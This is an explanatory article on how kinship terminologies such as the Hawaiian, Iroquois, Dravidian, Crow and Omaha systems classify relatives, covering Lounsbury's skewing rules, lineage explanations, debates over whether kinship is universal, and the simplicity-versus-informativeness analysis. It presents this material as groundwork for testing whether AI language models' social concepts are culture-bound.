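# Non-Western kinship systems as a test of whether AI models' social concepts are culture-bound

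## How societies sort and name relatives

A kinship terminology is the set of words a language has for relatives and the way those words group people. English speakers call both a father's brother and a mother's brother *uncle*, and use *father* for only one man. Speakers of Hawaiian traditionally used a single word for all three men. Anthropologists have recorded such differences since the mid-nineteenth century, and they sort most of the world's terminologies into a handful of types, most of them named after a people, such as Hawaiian, Iroquois, Crow and Omaha.

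More recently, mostly in 2026, AI researchers took up the same material to study whether the social concepts that language models learn belong to one culture. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it in English. When someone asks a model who counts as a father in a Hawaiian-type system, it may reason within that system or fall back on the English category. Judging its answer requires knowing the correct one, which is far from obvious for some of these systems.

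Anthropologists describe relatives from the position of one person, whom they call ego. They write the path from ego to a relative in capital letters: F for father, M for mother, B for brother, S for son, Z for sister (since S is already used), D for daughter, H for husband and W for wife. The letters run outwards from ego, so MBS is ego's mother's brother's son. Each such path is a kin type. A kin term is a word that speakers use for one or more kin types. English *uncle* covers at least four kin types (FB, MB, FZH and MZH), and *cousin* covers eight among first cousins alone.

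Every kinship path can also be traced in reverse. If a boy is Anton's mother's brother's son (MBS), then Anton is that boy's father's sister's son (FZS). Anthropologists call the two relations reciprocals. A terminology that groups certain relatives together has to group their reciprocals to match.

### One family under seven systems

In an invented family, ego is a man, Anton, who has a brother, Ben, and a sister, Zoe. Their father, Felix, has a brother, Frank, and a sister, Flora. Their mother, Maria, has a brother, Martin, and a sister, Marta. Frank, Flora, Martin and Marta each have one son and one daughter, so Anton has eight first cousins.

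English speakers call all eight cousins. Speakers of many other languages divide them by whether the two siblings who link them to Anton, his parent and theirs, are the same sex. Anthropologists call the children of same-sex siblings parallel cousins and the children of opposite-sex siblings cross-cousins. Frank is the brother of Anton's father, Felix, and Marta is the sister of his mother, Maria, so Frank's and Marta's children are Anton's parallel cousins. Flora is Felix's sister and Martin is Maria's brother, so Flora's and Martin's children are Anton's cross-cousins.

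The table shows what Anton would call each relative under seven systems. Each term is translated as the English word for the closest relative it covers. Outside the English-type column, "uncle" means a word that applies to the mother's brother but not the father's brother, and "aunt" means a word that applies to the father's sister but not the mother's sister.

| Anton's relative | English-type | Hawaiian | Iroquois | Dravidian | Sudanese | Crow | Omaha |
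|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank (FB) | uncle | father | father | father | own term | father | father |
| Marta (MZ) | aunt | mother | mother | mother | own term | mother | mother |
| Martin (MB) | uncle | father | uncle | uncle, also father-in-law | own term | uncle | uncle |
| Flora (FZ) | aunt | mother | aunt | aunt, also mother-in-law | own term | aunt | aunt |
| Frank's and Marta's sons (FBS, MZS) | cousin | brother | brother | brother | own term for each | brother | brother |
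| Frank's and Marta's daughters (FBD, MZD) | cousin | sister | sister | sister | own term for each | sister | sister |
| Martin's son (MBS) | cousin | brother | cross-cousin | cross-cousin, also brother-in-law | own term | son | uncle |
| Martin's daughter (MBD) | cousin | sister | cross-cousin | cross-cousin, also wife | own term | daughter | mother |
| Flora's son (FZS) | cousin | brother | cross-cousin | cross-cousin, also brother-in-law | own term | father | nephew |
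| Flora's daughter (FZD) | cousin | sister | cross-cousin | cross-cousin, also wife | own term | aunt | niece |

The English-type system, which most of the literature calls Eskimo or Inuit, separates parents and siblings from everyone else and ignores which side of the family a relative is on. The Hawaiian system distinguishes relatives only by sex and generation, while Sudanese systems have a word for nearly every position. The Hawaiian system and the remaining four all involve merging, the use of one term for kin types that English speakers separate. Frank shares Felix's term in five of the seven columns. Anthropologists call a man in Frank's position a classificatory father and a woman in Marta's a classificatory mother.

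In the Iroquois system, Frank, the brother of Anton's father, is also a father to Anton, so Frank's son is Anton's brother. Anton is a father to that brother's son, as he is to the son of his brother Ben, because he counts as a brother of each boy's father. The children of Anton's sister Zoe are his nephew and niece because he is their mother's brother. Zoe likewise calls Ben's children nephew and niece, but she would call a sister's children her own. Much of the terminology therefore follows from classing the father's brother as a father and the mother's sister as a mother.

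*Crow-Omaha* (Trautmann and Whiteley 2012), a collection of essays on the two hardest systems in the table, includes a small grid that sorts terminologies by whether the father's brother shares a term with the father and whether he shares one with the mother's brother. English groups him with the mother's brother but not with the father. The Iroquois, Crow, Omaha and Dravidian systems do the reverse. Hawaiian uses one term for all three men and Sudanese uses a separate term for each, so both differ from English on only one point. By this measure, English is further from Iroquois than from Hawaiian, even though the Hawaiian practice of calling every uncle "father" may sound more foreign to an English speaker.

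The Dravidian system takes its name from the language family of South India. It groups first cousins the same way the Iroquois system does, but cross-cousins are also the preferred or prescribed spouses, and the kin terms reflect this. A Tamil speaker uses one word for a mother's brother and a father-in-law, and another for a father's sister and a mother-in-law. Trautmann and Whiteley state the rule that a man's female cross-cousins are equivalent to his wife, and a woman's male cross-cousins to her husband. The rule is about kin terms, which stay much the same even though some Dravidian-speaking societies prefer marriage with the mother's brother's daughter and others with the father's sister's daughter.

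Anthropologists long treated Dravidian and Iroquois kinship systems as one type because the difference shows only among more distant kin. Suppose Anton's mother, Maria, has a female cross-cousin (Anton's MMBD) who has children. The Iroquois system classifies these children by the sex of the two linking parents, Maria and her cousin. Both are women, so the children are parallel cousins, and Anton calls them brother and sister. In the Dravidian system, it also matters that the two women are cross-cousins. Each should marry a man from the other's set of siblings and parallel cousins, so each woman's husband counts as a brother to the other woman, and their children are cross-cousins who may marry. Across all kinds of second cousin, the two systems agree in exactly half the cases and give opposite classifications in the rest. A question about first cousins can distinguish the two systems only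 if it includes in-law terms.

### Working out the Crow and Omaha terms

The last two columns of the table show what anthropologists call skewing, the use of one term for relatives of different generations. Under the Omaha system, Anton calls Martin's son "uncle", even if the boy is a small child. Under the Crow system, he calls the same boy "son".

In 1859, a Kaw chief in Kansas described a kinship system in which a mother's brother's son is called an uncle. Lewis Henry Morgan, the American lawyer who founded the comparative study of kinship, doubted him. The next year, on the Iowa reservation in Nebraska, Morgan checked with White Cloud, an Iowa man who spoke good English. In Morgan's account, which Trautmann and Whiteley quote, White Cloud pointed to a boy nearby and called him an uncle. The boy's father, White Cloud's mother's brother, was an uncle too.

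In 1964 the linguist and anthropologist Floyd Lounsbury showed that a few rules generate such terms exactly. The rules rewrite a long path as a shorter one until what remains is a relative for whom there is a basic word. Crow and Omaha terminologies have two of them in common:

- **Merging.** A sibling of the same sex as the person next to them in the path counts as that person. FB becomes F, and MZ becomes M. In reverse, a man's brother's child becomes his own child, and so does a woman's sister's child.
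- **Half-siblings.** A parent's child counts as a sibling. FS becomes B, and MD becomes Z.

Together they produce the parallel cousins. Frank's son is FBS, which merging turns into FS and the half-sibling rule into B, "brother".

The skewing rule is added to these, and it differs between the two systems. Trautmann and Whiteley report it for the most common variants, which Lounsbury labelled Type I. In Omaha, a father's sister (FZ) counts as a sister (Z), and reciprocally a woman's brother's child counts as her sibling. In Crow, a mother's brother (MB) counts as a brother (B), and reciprocally a man's sister's child counts as his sibling. In Type I the rule applies only where the aunt or uncle is a link to another relative, so Flora herself stays "aunt" and Martin stays "uncle", as in the table.

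The cross-cousins then come out as follows, for a male ego.

| System | Kin type | After the skewing rule | After merging | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha | MBS | MB | – | uncle |
| Omaha | MBD | MZ | M | mother |
| Omaha | FZS | ZS | – | nephew |
| Omaha | FZD | ZD | – | niece |
| Crow | FZS | FB | F | father |
| Crow | FZD | FZ | – | aunt |
| Crow | MBS | BS | S | son |
| Crow | MBD | BD | D | daughter |

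In the top row, Martin is the brother of Anton's mother, Maria. The rule treats a woman's brother's son as her brother, so Martin's son is also Anton's mother's brother (MB), or "uncle". The rule can apply again, reducing Martin's son's son to Martin's son and then to Martin, so the term "uncle" continues down the male line. On the Crow side, Flora is the sister of Anton's father, Felix. The rule there treats a man's sister's son as his brother, so Flora's son is Anton's father's brother (FB), and merging makes him a "father". His children are then Anton's brothers and sisters, because a father's children are siblings.

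The sex of ego also matters. Under the Omaha rules, Flora's son reduces to ZS (sister's son) for both Anton and Zoe. Anton calls him "nephew", but Zoe calls him "son" because a woman's sister's son merges with her own son. In the Crow system, Anton calls Martin's son "son", while Zoe calls him "nephew". A question that names the system but leaves out who is speaking may therefore have no single right answer.

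Lounsbury distinguished four types of Crow terminology and four of Omaha, and found real examples of seven of the eight. In the strongest versions, Type IV, even the terms for aunts and uncles change generation. Under Omaha Type IV, the father's sister is called "sister" and the mother's brother is called "grandfather".

The Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, have a different Crow variant, which Jones (2022) works through in *Yet another view of Trobriand kinship categories, from optimality to conceptual structure*, drawing on Lounsbury's analysis. In this variant, the father's sister (FZ) counts as the father's mother (FM). The father's sister's daughter (FZD) therefore becomes the father's mother's daughter (FMD), whom the half-sibling rule turns into FZ and the skewing rule then turns into FM. She is called *tabu*, the word for a grandparent. Someone who had learned the textbook Crow table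 would call her "aunt" and get the Trobriand word wrong, even though both variants use one term for FZ and FZD.

Read (2021), in *Comment on German Dziebel*, derives the Type I Omaha pattern more briefly, starting from kin terms rather than genealogical paths. He takes an Iroquois terminology and adds one equation, that the "son" of a "maternal uncle" is a "maternal uncle". The maternal uncle's daughter is that son's sister, so she is also the sister of a "maternal uncle". This makes her a sister of the mother, and therefore a "mother". The reciprocals of these two results make the father's sister's children "nephew" and "niece". Nothing now leads to the two cross-cousin positions, so they drop out of the terminology.

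Read follows the consequences up to the grandparents' generation, where the son of a grandmother's brother becomes a "grandfather". The result is the terminology of the Fox, a people of the American Midwest whose terms were Lounsbury's model case for Type I. Anthropologists had disagreed about whether an Iroquois terminology could turn into a skewed one. David Kronenfeld, who studied skewing among the Fanti of Ghana, had written that it seemed impossible. Read's derivation shows that the change is logically possible, but it cannot show that any society's terminology changed this way.

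### Why some societies skew

Rules can predict which relatives share a term without explaining why people group them that way. The oldest explanation, and still the usual one, is based on lineages, groups whose members trace descent through one sex only. In the version students learn, given on Palomar College's teaching site *Kin Naming Systems*, relatives share a term because they belong to the same lineage.

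Suppose Anton's people are patrilineal, so that children belong to their father's lineage. Maria, Marta and Martin then belong to one lineage, and so do Martin's son and daughter. This makes Anton's Omaha terms for them look simple, since "uncle" means roughly a man of his mother's lineage and "mother" a woman of it. Flora and Zoe are both women of Anton's own lineage, so their sons stand in the same relation to him, and he calls both "nephew".

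If Anton's people are instead matrilineal, Felix, Frank, Flora and Flora's children all belong to one lineage. Anton calls its men "father" and its women "aunt", which is the Crow pattern. Martin, Anton and Ben belong to another lineage, and Anton calls the children of any of them "son" and "daughter".

The lineage account is a rival to Lounsbury's. Lounsbury holds that the Omaha word has a central meaning, mother's brother, and that rules extend it to a boy like Martin's son. On the lineage account, Martin's son is an "uncle" in as full a sense as Martin is. The anthropologists Bronislaw Malinowski and Edmund Leach had already taken opposite sides on this issue in the Trobriand case. Malinowski held that kin terms start with close family and extend to others, while Leach held that they label social categories with no special tie to genealogy. Trautmann and Whiteley point out that one can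 use Lounsbury's rules to describe the terms without believing that the rules model anybody's thinking.

The two accounts predict the same words for all eight first cousins, so correct use of those words does not reveal which account a speaker has in mind. Their predictions differ for the mother's father. In a patrilineal society he belongs to the mother's lineage, as her brother does, yet Fox speakers call him "grandfather", not "uncle". The lineage account needs a further principle about generations to explain why he is not called "uncle".

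Even so, Crow and Omaha systems are strongly associated with descent. In the *Ethnographic Atlas*, George Peter Murdock's coded survey of the world's societies, 89% of the Omaha cases have patrilineal descent and 85.7% of the Crow cases have matrilineal descent. Whiteley and McConvell cite and build on these figures in *How Crow-Omaha Skewing Spreads*.

But many societies have lineages without skewing, including the matrilineal Iroquois. Some societies with skewing also don't fit the pattern. The Fox have Omaha terms but no unilineal descent groups, and the Yuchi of the Ohio Valley have been on record since 1929 as having Omaha terms and matrilineal descent groups. Leslie White proposed in 1939 that skewing appears once a clan system has grown strong, or "mature", but no one has found a good way to measure that strength.

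Read offers a mechanism that might replace White's idea. In an Iroquois terminology, the male line down from the mother's brother runs uncle, cross-cousin, son, grandson. But Anton also uses "son" and "grandson" for boys of his own patrilineage, so the kin terms cut across the lineages. Adding the one equation removes this overlap, because every man in the male line below the uncle also becomes "uncle". Read does not think that every society must make this change. People can tolerate the inconsistency, perhaps for a long time, but he expects the pressure to change to grow as lineages come to matter more. This fits the one-way relation rather well, though Read is as vague as White about when the change happens.

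The German jurist Josef Kohler proposed another old explanation, based on second marriages, which Parkin revisits in *Revisiting Kohler, Gifford and Rivers*. If Anton's father, Felix, may take the daughter of his wife's brother, Martin, as a second wife, she may become Anton's stepmother and her brother a stepmother's brother. This gives the Omaha terms "mother" and "uncle". If Anton may marry Martin's widow, Martin's children may become his stepchildren, which gives the Crow terms "son" and "daughter". By the middle of the twentieth century, most specialists had rejected the idea as a general cause. The Caddo of the lower western Mississippi Valley show one difficulty. They class a mother's brother's children with their own, as the Crow pattern requires, but they treat the mother's brother's wife with formal respect, like a daughter-in-law, which is hard to reconcile with seeing her as a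 future spouse.

In 2021, Whiteley and McConvell studied how skewing spreads from one people to another. They compared the histories of kin terms in Indigenous Australia and North America with what archaeologists know about migrations. For Australia they propose four stages. A language starts with separate words for MB and MBS. Speakers then begin to use the MB word for MBS as well, in some situations. Later they always do so, and the original MBS word disappears. Finally, they adopt a new word for MB, often from neighbours, and the old MB word comes to mean only MBS.

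The word *kaala*, which occurs across a large family of Australian languages, seems to have changed meaning as it spread. On the Queensland coast it means mother's brother. In part of northern Queensland it covers both the mother's brother and his son. Far to the west and south it means cross-cousin and, by extension, spouse. Whiteley and McConvell think migrants carried the word out of the north-east in its skewed sense, which covers both generations, and later stopped using it for the mother's brother.

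In North America, speakers often adopted skewing from their neighbours but kept their own kin terms. Cherokee is the only Iroquoian language with skewing. Its word for the father's sister is related to words in Wyandot and Seneca that mean only father's sister, but Cherokee speakers extended it to her daughter. Whiteley and McConvell infer that they copied the idea from Muskogean-speaking neighbours with whom they intermarried. Hopi looks similar. It is the only language in the large Uto-Aztecan family with skewing, none of its kin terms is a loanword, and the neighbouring Pueblo peoples, who speak unrelated languages, all skew.

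They also find that Omaha skewing tends to occur in patrilineal groups that expand into their neighbours' land, and its mirror image, Crow skewing, in matrilineal communities that stay in place and absorb newcomers. Both are associated with crowding and competition for resources. The sparsely populated Arctic, Great Basin and Plateau have no skewed systems. Among the Central Algonquian peoples of the Great Lakes, the Omaha pattern begins at about the latitude where the growing season becomes long enough for intensive maize farming.

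Whiteley and McConvell suggest that the practice spreads marriages more widely. Once Martin's daughter counts as Anton's "mother", he cannot marry her, and his family has to look for allies further away. The word histories are the best-supported part of their argument. They infer the advantage in competition from maps and dates, and present it as a hypothesis for others to test in other regions.

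Their findings also make the percentages they cite weaker evidence. If societies borrow skewing from neighbours and inherit it from ancestors, fifty Omaha-type societies are not fifty independent confirmations. Passmore and Jordan (2020), in *No universals in the cultural evolution of kinship terminology*, used language family trees to correct for common ancestry. They tested 18 anthropological theories that tie types of terminology to marriage, descent or residence on 176 societies in three language families, Austronesian, Bantu and Uto-Aztecan. Of 57 tests, 19 supported the theory being tested. Only two theories held in more than one family, and none held in all three. In Bantu, the only well-supported shift between types runs from Iroquois to Omaha, the same direction as in Read's derivation.

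The evidence for even the most intuitive link, between cross-cousin marriage and separate words for cross-cousins, depends on how the link is measured. Passmore and Jordan found strong support in Bantu languages for a link between Iroquois-type terms and a preference for cousin marriage. *Kinbank*, a later database of 210,903 kin terms from 1,229 spoken languages, found no evidence in the same family of a link between cross-cousin marriage and the use of one word for father and father's brother. Inferring a society's marriage customs from its kin terms, or the reverse, would therefore be rash.

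### Where the types come from, and how rough they are

Morgan began with the Iroquois of New York, who told him that a father's brother is equally a father. To find out how widespread this practice was, he sent questionnaires to missionaries, American consuls and scholars around the world and made several journeys to the American West. He published the results in 1871 as *Systems of Consanguinity and Affinity of the Human Family*. He distinguished "classificatory" terminologies, which use the same term for a father and his brother, from "descriptive" ones, such as English, which do not. Anthropologists no longer accept his evolutionary account of the two classes.

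Robert Lowie split each class in two in the 1920s, and in 1949 Murdock's *Social Structure* fixed the six types and most of the names that textbooks still use. Murdock's criterion was the words for cousins. Popov (2021), in *Historical Typology Kinship Term Systems*, sets the scheme out as equations between cross-cousins, parallel cousins and siblings:

- Hawaiian: cross-cousin = parallel cousin = sibling
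- English-type: cross-cousin = parallel cousin ≠ sibling
- Iroquois, Crow and Omaha: cross-cousin ≠ parallel cousin = sibling
- Sudanese: all three different

These are four of the five ways to group siblings, parallel cousins and cross-cousins. The typology leaves out the fifth, which would class cross-cousins with siblings and keep parallel cousins separate. Its six types are very few compared with the 10,480,142,147 possible ways to label siblings, cousins, parents and parents' siblings, a count that Passmore and Jordan quote. Societies use only a small fraction of these possibilities, which raises the question of whether kin terms have a common core, but it does not follow that each society fits neatly into one of the six types.

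Many societies do not match these types exactly. The Cheyenne of the Great Plains group relatives in the Iroquois way in their parents' and children's generations, but call every relative in their own generation brother or sister. Because Murdock looked only at cousins, his databases class such peoples as Hawaiian, which Trautmann and Whiteley consider plainly wrong. The ancestor of the Uto-Aztecan languages seems to have had Hawaiian-style words for cousins and Sudanese-style words for parents' siblings. The Fox, the model case for Omaha Type I, use separate words for a mother (*negya*) and her sister (*negi'ha*), although the table above implies a single term.

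A community may also use two systems at once. Kronenfeld found that Fanti speakers switch between skewed and unskewed terms depending on the situation, and he came to think that skewing is always an overlay on an unskewed system. Gurindji speakers in northern Australia apply skewed terms to close relatives, mainly to mark them as people one may not marry. When they need to be clear, they call the skewed relative a "branch" and the actual mother the "trunk". In such communities, the correct term for a mother's brother's daughter depends on what the conversation is about.

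The peoples after whom the types are named supply only the names. Scholars applied the Omaha label to terminologies all over the world, and R. H. Barnes, who went back to the records on the Omaha nation, doubts that it describes even the Omaha well. By the late nineteenth century the Crow, who call themselves Apsáalooke, were apparently moving away from Crow terms towards the Cheyenne pattern. Statements about "the Omaha system" are therefore about a definition, and whether they hold for Omaha speakers, past or living, has to be checked separately.

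The word "non-Western" calls for the same caution, because the systems in the table do not divide into Western and non-Western ones. Arabic and Chinese speakers use Sudanese-type terms for their parents' siblings. Mandarin, for example, has separate words for a father's elder brother, a father's younger brother and a mother's brother. Latin made a similar distinction, with *patruus* for the father's brother and *avunculus* for the mother's. The languages descended from Latin later adopted the English-type pattern, and English *uncle* comes from *avunculus*. The English-type system also occurs outside the West. It is usually named after the Inuit in the literature, and Passmore and Jordan reconstruct it, with a probability of about 85%, for the ancestor of the Austronesian languages, a family that stretches from Madagascar to Hawaii.

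The distinction between cross and parallel relatives varies to some degree by region. Terminologies that make it are common in the Americas, Africa, Australia, Oceania and much of Asia, and rare in Europe and the Middle East. A model that handles Arabic or Chinese words for uncles has learned some distinctions that English doesn't make, but it has not been tested on terminologies that use the same word for a father and his brother.

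## What human kinship categories have in common

A speaker who uses one word for a father and his brothers may think of them all as members of a single category, or may think of one man as the father and the others as something like fathers. The kin terms are the same in both cases, but the difference matters for judging a language model. If people everywhere treat birth parents as the central case, a model that does the same reflects a general human tendency. If mainly Europeans think this way, the same behavior would be evidence that the model treats one society's categories as universal.

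### One mother or many

Extensionism is anthropologists' name for the view that kin terms start with close family. Malinowski and Lounsbury both held it. Jones recounts that in the Trobriand case, Lounsbury first gave each of thirteen kin terms a primary referent among ego's relatives, then added rules for everyone else. Harold Scheffler applied the same approach to Aboriginal Australia in 1978. He argued that a word for "mother" is polysemous, meaning that it has several distinct senses. The primary sense is the woman who gave birth to ego, and the wider senses derive from it.

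The best evidence for this comes from how speakers tell the senses apart. The linguist Wierzbicka (2016) gathers several cases in *Back to 'Mother' and 'Father'*. In Pitjantjatjara, a language of the Australian desert, *ngunytju* covers a mother, her sisters and many other women. Adding *mulapa*, "true", narrows it to the birth mother, and a phrase that joins the words for father and mother refers only to someone's biological parents. A dictionary of Arrernte, another Australian language, illustrates the first sense of its word for mother with a sentence about the mother "whose stomach I was in", and the second with a sentence saying that her sisters are all mothers too. The anthropologist Nancy Levine studied Tibetans whose custom allows brothers to share a wife, and found that women told their children which husband was the "real" father.

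Wierzbicka argues that a birth is a unique event, so a large class of women can hardly all be "like" the woman who gave birth to ego. She therefore gives *ngunytju* three senses: the birth mother, the mother's sister, and any woman who is like a mother's sister. Malinowski had similarly thought that the Trobriand word for mother, when applied to a mother's sister, meant something like "second mother".

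The opposing view is that the wide class is the basic meaning. Leach held a version of it for the Trobriands, and the linguist Felix Ameka defends another for West Africa in a published comment on Wierzbicka's article. Ameka says the Ewe word for father, *tɔ́*, has one general meaning that includes begetting the other person, protecting them, doing good things for them and standing above them. Ewe speakers who need to specify a biological tie qualify the word for child rather than the word for father, using a phrase that literally means "child from my penis". Ameka also suspects that the contrast between "biological" and "classificatory" parents comes from outsiders, and that splitting a word into senses may destroy a unity it has for its speakers.

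Phrases like "true mother" are weaker evidence against this view than they seem. English speakers talk of a true friend without giving *friend* two meanings. The phrase shows that Pitjantjatjara speakers can express the idea of a birth mother, but not that their everyday word for mother primarily means "birth mother".

Extensionists have a better argument. Wierzbicka points out that anyone who tries to define the wide class ends up referring to a birth, since the class has to be linked to ego through a particular woman. If no single definition covers both the birth mother and her sisters, the word must have more than one meaning. This argument is hard to rebut as a claim about definitions, but it is less convincing as a claim about what people have in mind, because speakers can often work out a term from other people's usage. Wierzbicka gives a Pitjantjatjara rule that says, roughly, that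 if a woman calls my mother's mother *ngunytju*, I can call that woman *ngunytju* too. A child could follow this rule without thinking about anyone's birth. How well the extensionist account fits may well differ between languages, and it seems to fit Ewe badly.

### Whether there is such a thing as kinship

In *A Critique of the Study of Kinship* (1984), the American anthropologist Schneider rejected an assumption shared by both sides of that dispute, that there was a common subject to argue about. He argued that his colleagues had taken a European folk idea, that blood ties are natural and uniquely binding, and used it to describe everyone else. He mocked what he called the Doctrine of the Genealogical Unity of Mankind, which holds that mothers everywhere are comparable because they all bear children. If a society attaches little importance to who bore whom, translating one of its words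 as "mother" brings in an idea that its members may not share, and every later comparison that relies on the translation repeats the mistake.

Schneider's book helped drive a generation of anthropologists away from kin terms. The anthropologist Leaf considers this an overreaction, because Schneider's criticism applied to only one stream of kinship theory and the others rested on different assumptions. Shapiro replies more directly in *Fifteen Complaints against the New Kinship Studies*, arguing that earlier fieldworkers regularly discovered that kinship had a basis in procreation, rather than assuming it.

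A follower of Schneider could answer that the standard field method would find genealogy anywhere because it assumes genealogy from the start. The fieldworker builds a family tree by asking people to name their parents, siblings and children. The Tibetan and Australian cases are harder to dismiss this way, since speakers draw those distinctions for their own purposes. But these cases show only that people recognise birth and begetting. They don't show how much weight people give these facts compared with feeding a child or living together, and on that point Schneider's warning still seems sound.

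In *What Kinship Is—And Is Not*, Sahlins tried to defend the concept of kinship without returning to biology. He defined kin as people who take part in one another's existence, so that what happens to one in a sense happens to the others. He called this "mutuality of being" and thought it existed in all human societies. It can come from birth, bringing up a child or sharing food. Margaret Kemarre Turner, an Arrernte speaker whom Wierzbicka quotes, describes something close to it. Turner writes that Aboriginal people do not see themselves as one person on their own, because each has "two people in us". But those two people are the mother and the father, so the passage is equally good evidence that kinship is based on parenthood.

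Mutuality of being is too broad. Close friends and old comrades may also share each other's joys and losses, and it is unclear what would exclude them. It also doesn't distinguish one kind of relative from another, so it doesn't predict that an Omaha speaker calls a mother's brother's son "uncle". It describes what it means to be kin, and it bears more on what relatives expect of each other than on which kinship term applies to whom.

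### The few kin words that may be universal

Wierzbicka accepts most of Schneider's charge but makes an exception for two words. She and her colleagues have spent decades looking for meanings that every language can express with a word or word-like expression. They list 65 basic meanings, such as "someone", "body", "before" and "good", and a few dozen compound ones. Eight of the compound meanings matter for kinship: mother, father, wife, husband, man, woman, child (in the sense of a young person) and be born. In these terms, a person's mother is a woman, and the person's body was inside her body for some time before the person was born.

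*Brother*, *sister*, *son*, *daughter*, *parent* and *sibling* are not on the list. Pitjantjatjara has *kuta* for an older brother and *malanypa* for a younger sibling of either sex, but no general word for a brother. Yolngu speakers in northern Australia have one word for a man's child and another for a woman's. Wierzbicka therefore defines *kamuru*, the Pitjantjatjara word for a mother's brother, without using "brother", as a man whose mother is my mother's mother and whose father is my mother's father.

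Even the notation for kin types relies on English categories. The B and S in MBS (mother's brother's son) stand for "brother" and "son", categories that many languages have no single word for. Ian Keen, an anthropologist who has worked on Yolngu kinship, defends such symbols as tools for comparison. He also points out that speakers of languages as different as Fanti, Japanese and Hindi define distant relatives by way of closer ones, much as an English speaker might define a first cousin as an uncle's or aunt's child. One Fanti speaker explained that an "uncle's child" is a "child", which is Crow-type skewing described without any mention of lineages. Wierzbicka replies that a formula which speakers could not put into their own language cannot describe how they think. Her objection counts against the symbols, but tracing a path from relative to relative seems to be an ordinary human practice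 whatever notation an outsider uses.

The case for "father" as a universal concept is weaker than the case for "mother". Popular reports have claimed that the Mosuo of south-west China have no word for father. The anthropologist Tami Blumenfield, who speaks the language, gives the word as *ada*, but adds that people in some villages just use the term for uncle. Ameka's Ewe example is a more serious problem, because if *tɔ́* has a single meaning that includes protection and authority, then no sense of it means "begetter" alone. Whether "father" is universal therefore depends on the earlier dispute over polysemy, so we cannot use it to settle that dispute. Ameka proposes "child of" as a better candidate, since some 2,000 African languages have a word for it, but the Yolngu words are evidence against this proposal.

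Another objection is that people may have a concept they have no word for. Wierzbicka concedes this and claims only that such a concept is not in everyday use. She also notes a double standard, in that scholars readily credit Pitjantjatjara speakers with an unnamed concept of a brother, but nobody credits English speakers with an unnamed concept of *malanypa*. These objections still leave a substantial finding, though a more modest one than a list of universal words. People everywhere seem able to single out the woman who gave birth to someone, and almost everywhere the man who begot them, with a word or a short phrase.

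### Simplicity against informativeness

Some regularities may have nothing to do with parenthood. No known language has a word that means only "grandfather or brother", or only "niece or grandson". Kemp and Regier (2012), in *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, proposed that two general pressures on category systems rule such words out, one to be simple and the other to let people communicate precisely. These pressures conflict, because a single word for all relatives would be very simple but nearly useless, while a separate word for each would be precise but hard to learn.

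They measured complexity, the opposite of simplicity, as roughly the length of the shortest set of definitions that generates all the terms. A word for a sibling who is older than ego *and* male has a short definition and picks out a compact group. Either-or categories, such as a sibling who is older *or* male, are rare and group people who have less in common.

Their other measure, communicative cost, is the information a listener still lacks after hearing the word. It is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the listener gives the relative the speaker means a probability *p* after hearing the word, the loss is log₂(1/*p*) bits. When *uncle* covers two equally likely men, *p* is 1/2 and the loss is one bit; with four equally likely men, the loss is two bits. The cost of a whole terminology is the average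 loss, weighted by how often people need to mention each relative.

To see how the weighting works, suppose people talk only about a father (F), his brother (FB) and the mother's brother (MB), and mention the father half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time.

| Pattern | Groups | Words | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudanese | F / FB / MB | 3 | 0 |
| English-type | F / FB and MB | 2 | 0.50 |
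| Iroquois | F and FB / MB | 2 | 0.69 |
| Hawaiian | F, FB and MB | 1 | 1.50 |

In the Iroquois row, a listener who hears the word for father assigns a probability of two-thirds to F and one-third to FB. The average loss is ½ × log₂(3/2) + ¼ × log₂ 3, or about 0.69 bits. English loses less because it has a separate word for the man mentioned most often. But if people mentioned the mother's brother half the time, perhaps because he arranged marriages, the two figures would swap. A terminology that grouped the father with the mother's brother and gave the father's brother his own word would also lose 0.69 bits under the original frequencies, but it would score worse on simplicity because it needs a more complicated definition than the Iroquois one.

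According to *Kinship and Human Thought* (Levinson, 2012), a commentary published alongside Kemp and Regier's study, the two researchers used Murdock's data on 487 kinship systems and looked at 56 relatives, for which there are about 10^55 possible systems. The actual systems are among the tiny fraction that are both simple and informative. Kemp and Regier call this trade-off between simplicity and informativeness near-optimal. In the terms of *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), the systems lie on or near a Pareto frontier, the set of systems that can't be made simpler without becoming less informative, or more informative without becoming more complex.

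Very different terminologies can lie close to the frontier, which undermines the idea that English categories are efficient and others are exotic departures from them. Which terminology serves a community best depends partly on which relatives its members need to talk about. The result also reveals little about kinship in particular, since *On the Optimality of Discrete Object Naming* (2025) points to similar patterns in colour words and object naming generally. A model could therefore learn compact and useful kin categories without sharing any specifically human idea of family.

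Common ancestry weakens this evidence too, as Levinson pointed out. Existing systems may cluster in one corner only because their ancestors started near it.

### Regularities across language families

Passmore and Jordan, whose tests of theories about marriage and descent gave such patchy results, also used family trees of languages to reconstruct how kinship terminologies change. They reasoned that if simplicity were the main force, terminologies should change in similar ways in every language family. In Austronesian, they found shifts from Crow to Hawaiian, from English-type to Hawaiian, and from Hawaiian to Iroquois. In Uto-Aztecan, they found the same three shifts and three others, including one from Iroquois back to Hawaiian. None of these shifts was well supported in Bantu, so the three families had no well-supported shift in common.

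Results can differ even within one language family. *A Phylogenetic Comparative Study of Bantu Kinship Terminology* found only limited support for links between kin terms and social organisation. Passmore and Jordan later used a newer and larger tree of the Bantu languages and found some support for a link between Omaha terms and patrilineal descent, which the earlier study had not found.

They partly blame Murdock's six types, which are so coarse that a real regularity could easily go unnoticed. For example, Lozi, spoken in western Zambia, and Tongan, spoken in Polynesia, both count as Hawaiian-type. But Lozi speakers distinguish cousins by the cousin's sex, while Tongan speakers distinguish them by whether the cousin is the same sex as the speaker.

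Hallam, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Structure Emerges During the Generalisation of Kin Terms to New Referents*, found a common pattern without sorting kinship systems into types. They asked how well the term for a parent's sibling predicts the term for that person's child, and the reverse. If English speakers merged *father* and *uncle* into "funcle" but kept *brother* and *cousin* apart, a funcle's child would sometimes be a brother and sometimes a cousin, and learners would have to remember which. Merging *brother* and *cousin* into "brousin" as well would remove the difficulty. Iroquois terms are already predictable in this way, because a "father's" son is a "brother" and an "uncle's" son is a cross-cousin.

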